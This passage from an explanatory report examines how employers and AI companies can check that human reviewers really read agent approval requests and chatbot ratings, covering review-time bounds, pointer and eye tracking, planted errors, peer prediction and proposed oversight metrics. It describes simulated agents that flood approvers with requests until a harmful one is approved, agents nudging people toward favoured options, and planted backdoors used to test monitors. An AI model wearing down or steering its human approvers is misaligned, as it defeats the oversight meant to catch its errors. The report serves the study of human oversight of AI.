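| Agent Authenticator with "mb" and "ha" | The same, and the person's passkey signed this action | Whether the person read the request |

A-Tag doesn't show when a tag was made, which is a serious gap if the tag is used to approve an action. An engineer could tag the deletion request after the backups were gone, and an auditor couldn't tell this from the tag. The server would have to require the tag before acting and keep its own record of when it arrived.

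A-Tag could also let a rater sign a file of ratings. This would stop a program from submitting ratings with nobody present, but a rater could still tag a file that a chatbot had filled in. An Agent Authenticator signature would identify the ratings as an agent's work, so a rater who wanted to hide the agent's involvement would have no reason to use one.

### Signing without reading

W3C defines user consent as agreement that "encompasses reading and understanding prompts". A passkey can record a touch or a fingerprint but not whether the person understood the prompt. Breckenridge and colleagues leave rubber-stamping out of their model and state that Countersign's signatures aren't evidence of due attention. Gharib and colleagues' system likewise isn't meant to prove that the user reviewed the file. Their prototype allows ten tags a minute, so someone could sign a file every six seconds.

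Stronger signatures can't prevent an agent from wearing down the person who gives them. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that flooded the approver with requests always got a harmful one approved when ASU's limits were off, and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when they were on. For a simulated approver who approved 30% of requests without reading them, the option to "allow similar" actions raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70%, because a careless approval also covered later actions.

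Asking for approval less often might help. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more likely to say yes with every request. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything, 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees, and 62% when it never asked. The ranking depends on how quickly people tire, which the researchers had to assume. Measuring how often real people approve without reading would require experiments on people.

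A signature makes it easier to hold someone responsible. If an engineer uses a phone's fingerprint sensor to approve deleting a folder of backups, the employer can later prove that the engineer's fingerprint authorized the deletion and that the phone displayed the correct folder. But the signature is equally valid whether the engineer checked every file or touched the sensor without looking at the screen.

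## Review time, reading traces and eye tracking

Timing is the simplest evidence about attention, but it can show only that an engineer didn't read a request. An engineer who approves a long list of files in two seconds can't have read it, so the approval isn't a review, however secure the signature on it. If the engineer takes ten minutes, they may have read every line, or they may have been away from their desk.

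### The least time a review can take

Adults silently read English nonfiction at about 240 words per minute on average, which gives a rough lower bound:

minimum review time = number of words / reading speed

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) had people compare pairs of chatbot answers. The prompt and both answers averaged 356 words, which take about a minute and a half to read. A rater who submitted a comparison every 20 seconds would have to read more than 1,000 words per minute to get through the text.

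A company shouldn't use the average reading time as its cutoff, because some people read faster and may be able to tell from the first sentence that an answer is bad. A cutoff of 30 seconds would be safer and would still catch anyone who clicks through the pairs without reading. Someone who read everything would be flagged only if they read faster than about 700 words per minute.

The same reasoning applies to a whole team. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a condition for review to be possible at all:

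*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Here *V* is the number of items that need review in some period, *L* is the time one item takes, and *C* is the time the reviewers have. Suppose five people each spend six hours a day checking comparisons like these, which gives them 1,800 minutes. At a minute and a half each, 1,000 comparisons take 1,500 minutes, so the team can read them all. If the company sends 2,000, the team needs 3,000 minutes and has only 60% of that, so the reviewers must skip or skim some comparisons. The company can work this out from a staff schedule and a count of items, without recording anyone's screen.

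Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but *L* is uncertain because a proper review also takes time to think. If each comparison takes another minute and a half of thinking, the team has only 30% of the time it needs.

Naito also cites evidence that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotions that gave them fewer hours per application. Those patents were less valid on average. A shortage of time may therefore lead reviewers to approve more as well as make more mistakes.

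If the work keeps growing, a round of hiring only postpones a shortage of reviewers. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the staff postpones the shortage by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Naito is writing about fields such as patents and peer review, where outsiders decide how much to submit. An employer has more control over the load, since it can run fewer agents or require fewer approvals.

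### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known case of reviews too short to be real comes from health insurance. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Insurance rules in many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

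At Cigna, software called PxDx compared the code for each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that when the two didn't match, doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

An average this low leaves room for only a few careful reviews. If the doctors had spent two minutes on 1% of the claims and no time on the rest, the average would already be 1.2 seconds. The number of denials is nearly as informative. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which would allow less than ten seconds for each even if the doctor did nothing else for eight hours every weekday.

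Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for common, relatively low-cost procedures. In a fuller reply, Cigna said that the process covers about 50 tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that patients have already received the care. Cigna also said that the software only matches codes and uses no AI, and that medical directors review claims where the codes don't match. Cigna didn't address the 1.2-second figure in that reply.

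Cigna's description helps explain why the doctors spent so little time on each claim, but what they did still wasn't a review. A doctor can confirm almost instantly whether two codes match, but the software has already made that decision, so the doctor adds little except a signature. Judging whether a particular patient needed the test takes far longer than 1.2 seconds. In one case that ProPublica followed, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the patient's record and found the test medically necessary.

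Patients have sued Cigna, and Courthouse News reports that a federal judge allowed part of their proposed class action to proceed, partly because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate medical need. The trial is due to start on November 30, 2027, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### How often users approve an agent's requests

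Developers of coding agents publish approval rates rather than review times. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. OpenAI has reported that users of its agent Codex approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they are tired, lack the expertise, or both.

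A careful reviewer can have the same 97% approval rate as one who rubber-stamps requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful engineer refuses those ten, plus 20 harmless ones that they would rather handle differently. A careless engineer also refuses 30 but picks them at random, which on average stops 0.3 of the ten dangerous requests.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it suspects that many users click by reflex. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. This suggests that they read plans, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rates for plans and prompts don't measure the same kind of judgment. Requests known to be dangerous provide better evidence. Anthropic showed one to each of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% refused it.

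The approval rate also leaves out requests that users never see. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. If users silence the most repetitive requests, the remaining ones may get more attention than the overall rate suggests. But a rule can also cover much more than its author realizes. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any Python program.

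Surveys provide only limited evidence of engagement. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. That is probably an upper estimate, since people tend to overrate their own diligence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been supervising the work as a whole instead of each step, which an approval rate would not show.

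Neither of Anthropic's posts gives the time users spend on each prompt. Those times would expose the fastest clicks, but they are less useful here than in Cigna's case because the requests are short. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". An engineer can read that command in a second, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains, and reading the file might take 20 minutes. An informed decision therefore takes far longer than reading the prompt, and an engineer who stared at the prompt for a full minute would be no better informed.

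Both companies now offer software that reviews most of these requests. Anthropic made this the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. The software blocks actions that look destructive or go outside the user's own systems, and it goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Naito's terms, this reduces *V*, the number of items that people must review, so they could spend longer on each. It also means that most of the actions go ahead without a human approving them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

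### Text that appears under the pointer

Total review time doesn't show which parts of the text a rater read. To record this, De Langis and colleagues blurred all the text on the page. Moving the pointer over the text made a small area readable, and the software logged how long the pointer stayed on each word. It ignored stops shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the pointer was probably just passing, and stops longer than four seconds, when the person had probably stopped paying attention. These records connect each movement to particular words, unlike the pointer records that help to detect agents.

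The researchers recruited 300 people on Prolific. Each person judged ten pairs of answers, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. In 54% of trials, participants went back to a section they had already left, most often the answer they ended up choosing. On average they stopped on only 55% of the words in the answers. Some skipping is normal, because readers barely pause on words like "a" and "the". But participants skipped more as an answer went on, especially in the answer they rejected, so they could easily miss a serious error in the last paragraph.

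The researchers then compared pairs of annotators who had chosen the same answer with pairs who hadn't.

| Behavior | Annotators who agreed | Annotators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to a section | More often | Less often |
| Went back and forth between the two answers | Less often | More often |
| Reading time per word | 315 milliseconds | 338 milliseconds |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% (not a significant difference) |

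These results would mislead a manager who assumed that slower raters were more careful. The most likely explanation is that difficult pairs take longer to read and also divide opinion. The difference in speed is only about 7%, much too small to judge an individual rater by. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality, and it was low in this study, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

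The record is more useful for showing what someone can't have read. If an engineer never uncovered the line with the wrong folder name, they couldn't have noticed it, however long they spent on the page. The researchers discarded the 1.9% of trials in which people had uncovered fewer than a tenth of the words. A labeling company could flag such trials, although a few may be accidental clicks. It could also ask a question about the end of each answer, as the researchers suggest.

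Some people in a pilot study complained that blurred text slowed them down, and the researchers recommend raising pay to cover the extra time. Blurring also doesn't establish who made the judgment, since a rater can uncover every word and still submit a chatbot's verdict. A program that reads the page's underlying text doesn't need to uncover anything, so it would leave an empty record unless it also moved the pointer over the words.

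### Answers that don't fit together

A company can also look for inattention in the answers. *Learning to Pay Attention* (Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis, 2026) is based on the idea that people who answer at random break patterns that attentive people follow. For example, someone who says they love parties will usually also say they enjoy meeting strangers, but someone answering at random may not.

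Their most consistent method links each question to a related one and learns from the whole dataset how often each pair of answers occurs together. It then calculates how probable each person's full set of answers is:

probability of all answers = probability of the first answer × probability of each other answer, given the answer to its linked question

The method flags the people with the least probable answers as possibly careless. It needs no trap questions and no examples of careless people, so a company could use it on data it has already collected.

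Across nine surveys, its AUROC ranged from barely above chance to .88. It did best on surveys in which several questions measured the same thing, and the size of the survey made no clear difference. Its usefulness also depended on how many people had failed the attention checks. In the personality questionnaire that produced the .88, only six of 308 people had failed, and a researcher would have had to examine the 50 people rated most suspicious to find five of them. In a survey on politics, the AUROC was lower, at .80, but more than a third of the 2,725 respondents had failed a check, including all of the 100 rated most suspicious.

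The researchers had to judge the method against attention checks, which are themselves unreliable. They argue that the method should not flag people with unusual but consistent opinions, because their answers still follow a pattern. For the same reason, it would probably not flag a chatbot that answers consistently. The method would also need changes to work on comparisons of chatbot answers, because each pair is different and a rater's choices on one pair may predict little about the next. A developer could include several similar pairs, but would have to pay for the repeated work.

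### Eye tracking

An eye tracker records where people look without making them move a pointer. Laboratory models shine infrared light at the eye and calculate the direction of gaze from the pupil and the light's reflection. Their error is typically about half a degree. The resulting error on the screen is

error on screen = viewing distance × tan(angle)

At 60 centimeters, an error of half a degree is about half a centimeter, which is usually small enough to identify the word someone is reading. Webcam trackers are often off by several degrees. An error of three degrees is about three centimeters, or several lines of text.

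Webcams are also too slow to follow reading closely. A reader's eyes rest on a word for about a quarter of a second and then jump to another in roughly 30 milliseconds. A webcam that records 30 frames a second takes one every 33 milliseconds, so it can miss the jump. De Langis and colleagues chose pointer tracking because webcams' frame rates and calibration are typically unsuitable for recording reading.

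A webcam can still provide coarser evidence. It may show whether an engineer was facing the screen, or whether a rater looked at both the left-hand and right-hand answers. It would not show whether the engineer read the one line that mattered, and the employer would need continuous video of the worker's face to get even the coarser evidence.

### Looking without noticing

Even a perfect record of someone's gaze wouldn't establish whether they noticed what they looked at, as the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe showed in 2013. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the final scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report seeing it, though an eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at its location.

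The gaze record would therefore have misled a reader about 12 experts who were working hard. They looked at the gorilla without noticing it, probably because they were searching for something small and round. The experiment doesn't show how often radiologists miss tumors, since nobody had asked them to look for gorillas and a gorilla isn't a medical finding. But a reviewer often has to catch a problem that nobody has described in advance. An engineer who scans a list of commands for the word "delete" might look straight at a wrong email address and not notice it.

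The eye-tracking record was more informative for the other eight radiologists who missed the gorilla, because they hadn't looked directly at it. An employer could likewise use gaze data to send reviewers back to parts of a document they had skipped. But to find out whether reviewers noticed a problem, the employer needs them to respond to it.

### Careful people who follow the model

Reviewers can also read everything and still adopt a model's judgment. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with quotations from community discussions, mainly about vaccines and health. People on Prolific chose labels for each quotation from a list of themes. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. The published version of the study covers 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations.

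On the main set of quotations, people took an average of 54 seconds per annotation without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, although the researchers had expected the suggestions to make them faster. The extra time may have gone on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. Either way, a manager checking for suspiciously quick work would have found nothing wrong.

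When people worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five annotators for each quotation chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. When they saw the suggestions, that rose to between 81% and 87%, even though some of them had been told that the suggestions came from AI. Attention checks would not have detected the change either, because people failed the study's comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without.

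Some of these people may have been persuaded for good reasons. The task was subjective, so the researchers can't assume the labels people chose alone were right. But the change matters either way to a developer who wants independent judgments. Annotators applied one theme, that people based their vaccine decisions on data, to four of the 200 quotations when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. GPT-4 also appeared much better at the task when the researchers scored it against the labels it had influenced. Its average F1 rose from .47 to .79, although its answers hadn't changed.

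Raters probably leave wrong AI labels in place partly because correcting them takes effort. In a dissertation at LMU Munich, Beck found that annotators were less likely to correct labels presented as AI-generated when they had to supply the right value as well as flag the error. People who were more skeptical of AI corrected the labels more accurately. A developer can reduce the problem by having raters record their own label before they see the model's, but then the suggestion can't save them any work. At an approval gate, the engineer sees the agent's proposal first by design.

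### Reviewers who know what is measured

Even a signal that works may stop working once reviewers know about it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value when people make it a target.

Suppose that 80% of careful reviews take at least 40 seconds, while only 20% of careless ones do. A review that long then multiplies the odds that the reviewer was careful by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the company then requires every review to last at least 40 seconds, careless reviewers will leave the page open until the time is up, and careful ones who would have finished early will wait too. Every review will then take at least 40 seconds, so reaching that time will multiply the odds by 1 and no longer be evidence of care.

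Workers do fake activity when they are monitored. In 2024 the US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees after allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. Shops openly sell "mouse jigglers", devices that keep a pointer moving so that a computer seems to be in use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, some Mechanical Turk participants had probably tampered with the script that recorded their typing. These cases involve faked activity rather than faked review time, but review time is even easier to fake because a reviewer only has to wait.

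Reading traces take more effort to fake, because the reviewer has to move the pointer over the text at a believable speed. But someone thinking about something else can still do that, and so can software. Keeping the measurement secret would keep it useful for longer, but it would mean monitoring people without their knowledge.

Employers may also set targets that discourage careful review. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna says the doctors have no incentive to deny claims. Scoring their speed could still discourage them from opening a file, whether they approve or deny the claim.

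An employer could instead disable the "approve" button for the first 30 seconds. An engineer who receives 200 requests a day would then spend 100 minutes waiting. Some engineers would use the time to read, but others would switch to another window or, if the software allowed it, turn the requests off.

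## Planted errors and known answers

An employer can test reviewers by inserting a known mistake, called a planted error, into the work they review. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of planted errors they find. Labeling companies run a similar test with known-answer items, which look like the rest of the work but already have a trusted label. Both tests measure whether someone examined the material and could judge it, which a timer or an eye tracker can't do. For example, an engineer can wait out a 30-second delay without reading anything, but has to look for a wrong folder name to spot it.

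### Known answers in labeling work

Suppose a company sends a rater 100 pairs of chatbot answers a day. For five of them, several experts have already agreed on the better answer, and the rater doesn't know which five. Unlike an attention check, where the rater only has to press the button named in the instructions, these five pairs require the same judgment as the other 95. If too few of the rater's choices on them match the experts', the company investigates.

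The trusted labels may themselves be wrong. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which German speakers on Prolific judged whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The researchers kept six of eight recruits after a 50-item qualification test and treated the majority's label as correct for 1,200 comments. An independent expert relabeled 120 of those comments and agreed with the majority on 88.3%. A company that used the majority's labels for those 120 comments as known answers would have marked the expert wrong on 14 of them.

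The expert agreed with 96.3% of the unanimous labels. Unanimous items are probably the easy ones, so a company that used only those would learn little about a rater's judgment on difficult comments.

### Errors in an approval request

At an approval gate, a test could work like this:

1. The employer copies a real request to delete old backups and adds one folder that the company still needs.
2. The server records that the request is a test, where neither the engineer nor the agent can see it.
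3. The request appears in the engineer's usual queue.
4. If the engineer refuses it, a message explains that it was a test. If the engineer approves it, the server discards the approval and shows what was wrong.

The employer should also count how often the engineer refuses harmless requests. Otherwise, an engineer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate.

### Fake weapons at the airport

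Airport screeners already work under tests like this. They search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, which almost never appear. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that inserts a stored image of a threat into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports the threat. Under European Union rules, screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

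Riz à Porta and colleagues studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of these projected images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests of whole US checkpoints, including body searches, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But the gap is wide enough to raise doubts about whether screeners who catch projected images also catch real weapons.

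The tests are also of little use if nobody collects the results. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office, charted the share of airports that did not report theirs between 2009 and 2014. GAO recommended that every airport submit complete results and has since marked the recommendation as implemented.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of the images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

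Even rarer targets can be harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs, who reported these figures in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, point out that one sign of breast cancer appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms.

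If an agent makes one dangerous request in a thousand, even an engineer who is trying to pay attention may miss it. But these experiments involved searching images, so the effect on someone reading commands could be smaller or larger.

Planted errors might reduce this problem as well as measure it, because they make errors more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T among similar letters. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials that always contained a T, and telling students afterward where it was, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials.

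The benefit didn't extend to other targets. When students had to look for either a T or an O and every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. In a version with eye tracking, planted targets raised the catch rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. Students looked at no more letters than before, but they looked sooner at letters that resembled the target the researchers planted most often. An employer who plants only wrong folder names may therefore train engineers to notice wrong folders, but not wrong email addresses.

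Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had less success with simulated tumors. They compared having two people read each image with having one person read it along with many added images containing planted tumors, for the same total work. The planted tumors raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people found more of the other tumors but also raised more false alarms, and they were about as good as before at telling tumors from harmless spots.

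False alarms stayed rare in Becker's experiments, perhaps because a T is easier to identify than a blurry oval. Many approval requests are ambiguous, like the oval, so planted errors could lead engineers to refuse more harmless requests.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose an engineer catches 18 of 20 planted errors. That is a catch rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the engineer's true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. An engineer with a true rate of 68% would have about a 2.3% chance of catching 18 or more, and one with a true rate of 99% would have about a 1.7% chance of catching 18 or fewer. So the employer can't tell from this test whether the engineer misses nearly a third of such errors or almost none.

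A perfect record is easier to interpret. If the true catch rate is *c*, the chance of catching *n* planted errors in a row is

*c*^*n*

An engineer who catches 90% of planted errors has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 in a row. So an engineer who catches 29 in a row has shown, with 95% confidence, a catch rate of at least 90%. The table gives the number of straight catches needed to show other catch rates, and the total number of requests the engineer would review if one in a hundred were a test.

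| Catch rate to support | Straight catches needed | Requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 95% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 |

If a reviewer handles 200 requests a day, it would take about three working weeks of testing to support a claim that they catch 90% of planted errors, and about seven months to support a claim of 99%. If the reviewer misses one planted error, the 90% claim needs 46 tests instead of 29.

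An employer could plant errors more often, but each test takes up the engineer's time. Pooling a whole team's results would show the average catch rate sooner but might hide one person who catches nothing. All these figures describe only the kinds of error the employer plants.

### Reviewers who never object

An employer that knows how often an agent is wrong can also learn something from ordinary approvals. If a share *e* of the agent's outputs are wrong, and an attentive reviewer would catch a share *c* of those, the chance that the reviewer approves *n* outputs in a row is

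(1 − *e* × *c*)^*n*

Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong and an attentive reviewer would catch 80% of the errors. That reviewer should reject about 4% of outputs, so the chance of 200 approvals in a row is 0.96²⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. Someone who approves everything without looking would be certain to produce the same record. A run of 200 approvals therefore multiplies the odds that the reviewer is rubber-stamping by about 3,500.

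A shorter run of approvals is much weaker evidence. An attentive reviewer has a 44% chance of approving 20 outputs in a row, and it takes 74 approvals to bring the chance below 5%. The result also depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, an attentive reviewer would have about a 20% chance of approving all 200. The employer therefore needs to audit a sample of outputs carefully before it accuses anyone.

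A reviewer who knows about the calculation can defeat it by rejecting one output in 25 at random. This would give a normal override rate but catch only about 4% of planted errors, so it makes sense to measure both.

### Proposals for AI companies

Two papers from 2026 propose using such measures to check how well people oversee AI agents. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues focus on agents that help AI companies develop new models. They calculate that less than 0.01% of agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. OpenAI's reports imply a figure of 0.001% to 0.01% for its internal coding agents. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them.

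Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has planted failures in records of agents' work to test both companies' automated monitors. They say that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. They want companies to report two figures:

- **Missed flaws:** the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.
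- **Overridden proposals:** the share of deliberately flawed proposals that people reject when they make decisions reserved for humans, such as whether to release a model.

The combined miss rate for monitors and reviewers could be low when the reviewers do poorly. If the monitors catch 99% of planted flaws, the company misses at most 1%, even if its reviewers catch nothing. Companies should therefore also publish the reviewers' own catch rate, including on flaws the monitors missed.

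How often people override proposals is a more direct test of rubber-stamping. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each agent was secretly assigned an option to favor, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The result would be more informative if we knew how often people would have chosen the same option without an agent, but it suggests that a decision approved by a human may reflect the agent's preference.

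Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measures for people who supervise AI in software security. They include these:

| What the reviewer needs | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted errors without help from AI |
| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available |
| Independent judgment | Share of decisions recorded before the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation |
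| Vigilance | Catch rate during normal work, and override rate compared with the AI's error rate |

Measuring what share of planted errors a reviewer catches, both in a separate test and during normal work, could show why they miss some. A reviewer who catches 90% in the test but 40% during normal work probably either isn't paying attention or has too little time. One who catches 40% in both may not know enough.

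Ghanem argues that a reviewer who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. This is a good rule for a long record but too strict for a short one, given the 44% chance of 20 straight approvals.

Ghanem also suggests comparing how often reviewers miss the AI's own errors and errors from elsewhere:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors

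If a reviewer misses 30% of the agent's own errors but only 10% of those that colleagues planted, the ratio is 3. A ratio that high would mean the planted errors make the reviewer look much better at the job than they are. One possible reason is that the reviewer has come to share the agent's assumptions after reading its explanations. To calculate the ratio, the employer has to find the agent's own errors in some other way, such as a slow audit by several experts. Ghanem's paper reports no experiments, so it gives no typical ratio for human reviewers.

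### Scoring without known answers

There is often no correct answer to which of two chatbot replies is better. Peer prediction is a way to score raters by comparing their answers with each other's. A company can't just reward agreement, because if most comments are harmless, raters can agree most of the time by calling everything harmless. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, build on a method that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For yes/no labels, it amounts to this:

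score = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items

To measure agreement across different items, the company compares one rater's label for one comment with another rater's label for a different comment, so any match is unrelated to the comments' content.

In this invented example, 80% of comments are harmless. Careful raters and a chatbot each label 90% of comments correctly, and their errors are independent. The last column shows the effect of correcting for chatbot use.

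| Pair of raters | Agreement on the same comment | Agreement across different comments | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 82% | 62% | 20 | 10 |
| One careful, one who always picks "harmless" | 74% | 74% | 0 | 0 |
| Both copy the same chatbot | 100% | 62% | 38 | 0 |

The basic score rewards effort, since the careful pair gets 20 points and the lazy rater gets none. But raters who consult the same chatbot agree on everything, including its mistakes, and score almost twice as high as the careful pair.

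To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues have the company label the comments with a chatbot too. The company then calculates one score for the comments the chatbot called harmless and another for those it called harmful, and averages the two. Within each group, raters who copied the chatbot agree just as often across different comments as on the same one, so they score zero. Careful raters still earn points because they agree with each other on comments the chatbot mislabeled.

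Zhang and colleagues tested this on real datasets in which they replaced some raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. On 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, the corrected score separated cheats from the original raters with an average AUROC of .85, compared with .70 for the basic score. On three datasets of offensive comments, the corrected score was better by only .01 to .02. In most cases, labeling half of the items with the chatbot was enough for the corrected score to beat the basic score.

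The correction works best if the company uses the same model as the cheating raters. Even then, it doesn't remove all of the agreement between copied answers, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The guarantee also covers only simple cheating, such as copying some answers and doing the rest honestly. Raters who worked out their own answers and then blended them with a chatbot's could sometimes beat honest raters. The method also depends on people noticing things that models miss. The five models in the study are now old, and newer ones may miss less.

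Researchers have also applied peer prediction to AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict the other answers to the same question. The score can serve as a training signal when nobody knows the correct answer.

### When a model takes the test

Except for the corrected version of peer prediction, these tests measure judgment without showing whose it was. A rater who hands the work to a good model may pass them more easily than one who does it honestly, just as AI-assisted workers often score higher on other tasks.

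Suppose a company requires raters to get at least 17 of 20 known-answer items right. A person who works alone and is right 85% of the time has a 65% chance of passing, while a person who copies a model that is right 95% of the time has a 98% chance. The odds that a rater did the work themselves therefore fall by about a third if they pass and rise 22-fold if they fail. Raising the pass mark to 18 would lower the two chances of passing to about 40% and 92%, so copiers would make up an even larger share of those who pass.

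Copying is also cheap. In the TikTok study, human labels cost about 8.3 cents each and GPT-5.2's cost about a tenth of a cent. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better than those trained on human labels, but GPT-5.2 had labeled more than six times as many comments, so its individual labels may not have been better. Still, Hakimi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT matched trained annotators' labels more often than crowd workers did, so a model could well have an advantage on known-answer items.

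A company could choose items that experts find clear but popular models get wrong. A rater who repeatedly makes the same mistakes as one model has probably copied it. These mistakes would have to be ones that people rarely make, and the company would have to replace the items as models improve.

An engineer at an approval gate could ask another model to check each request and reject whatever that model flags. The catch rate could be excellent, which might satisfy an employer who only wants to stop bad deletions. However, Ghanem warns that models trained on similar data tend to share blind spots, so the checking model might find the errors that colleagues planted but miss the ones that the agent makes itself. The coincident-failure ratio could reveal this, whereas the catch rate alone would make the arrangement look safe.

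### Recognizable and dangerous errors

Planted errors can also be too easy to recognize. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their airport. The screeners judged that 34% of them had a visual flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were far more common for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags (8%). Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons.

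Recognizing planted errors as fake would also inflate the catch rate. If an engineer recognizes a third of them and always catches those, but catches only 40% of the others, the measured rate will be 60%. Known-answer items also become recognizable with repeated use. If a company gives each rater five a day from a pool of 50, each rater will have seen every item three times, on average, after 30 working days. Raters can also share the answers with each other. Ghanem recommends keeping the test items secret and changing them regularly.

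Unlike a projected image of a bomb, a planted error in software can do real damage if the test goes wrong. A backdoor that a reviewer misses could end up in the finished product, and a planted deletion request could delete real data. The server should refuse to carry out any test request, even after approval. Planting errors that would be harmless if they went live, such as a request to delete a decoy folder, would be safer still, but an engineer might recognize the decoy. The company should also keep approvals of planted errors out of its training data, or the agent may learn that people like such requests.

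Secret tests can damage trust as well. In 2021 the maintainers of Linux, an open-source operating system, banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after its researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to test reviewers. The researchers said none of it had entered the finished system, but the maintainers objected to being experimented on without consent.

Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted tumors because they didn't think a clinic could deceive its radiologists. An employer can likewise announce that tests will occur without saying when. Reviewers may then be more careful than usual, and Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate how many real problems people catch. An engineer might also approve an alarming request, assuming it is only a test, so the employer should count every approval of a planted error as a miss, whatever the engineer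 says afterward.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a review of earlier experiments, describes one in which falsely telling people that they had missed targets helped them find more rare ones. But a reviewing engineer who discovered such a lie would have good reason to ignore the next warning, even if it was about a real mistake.

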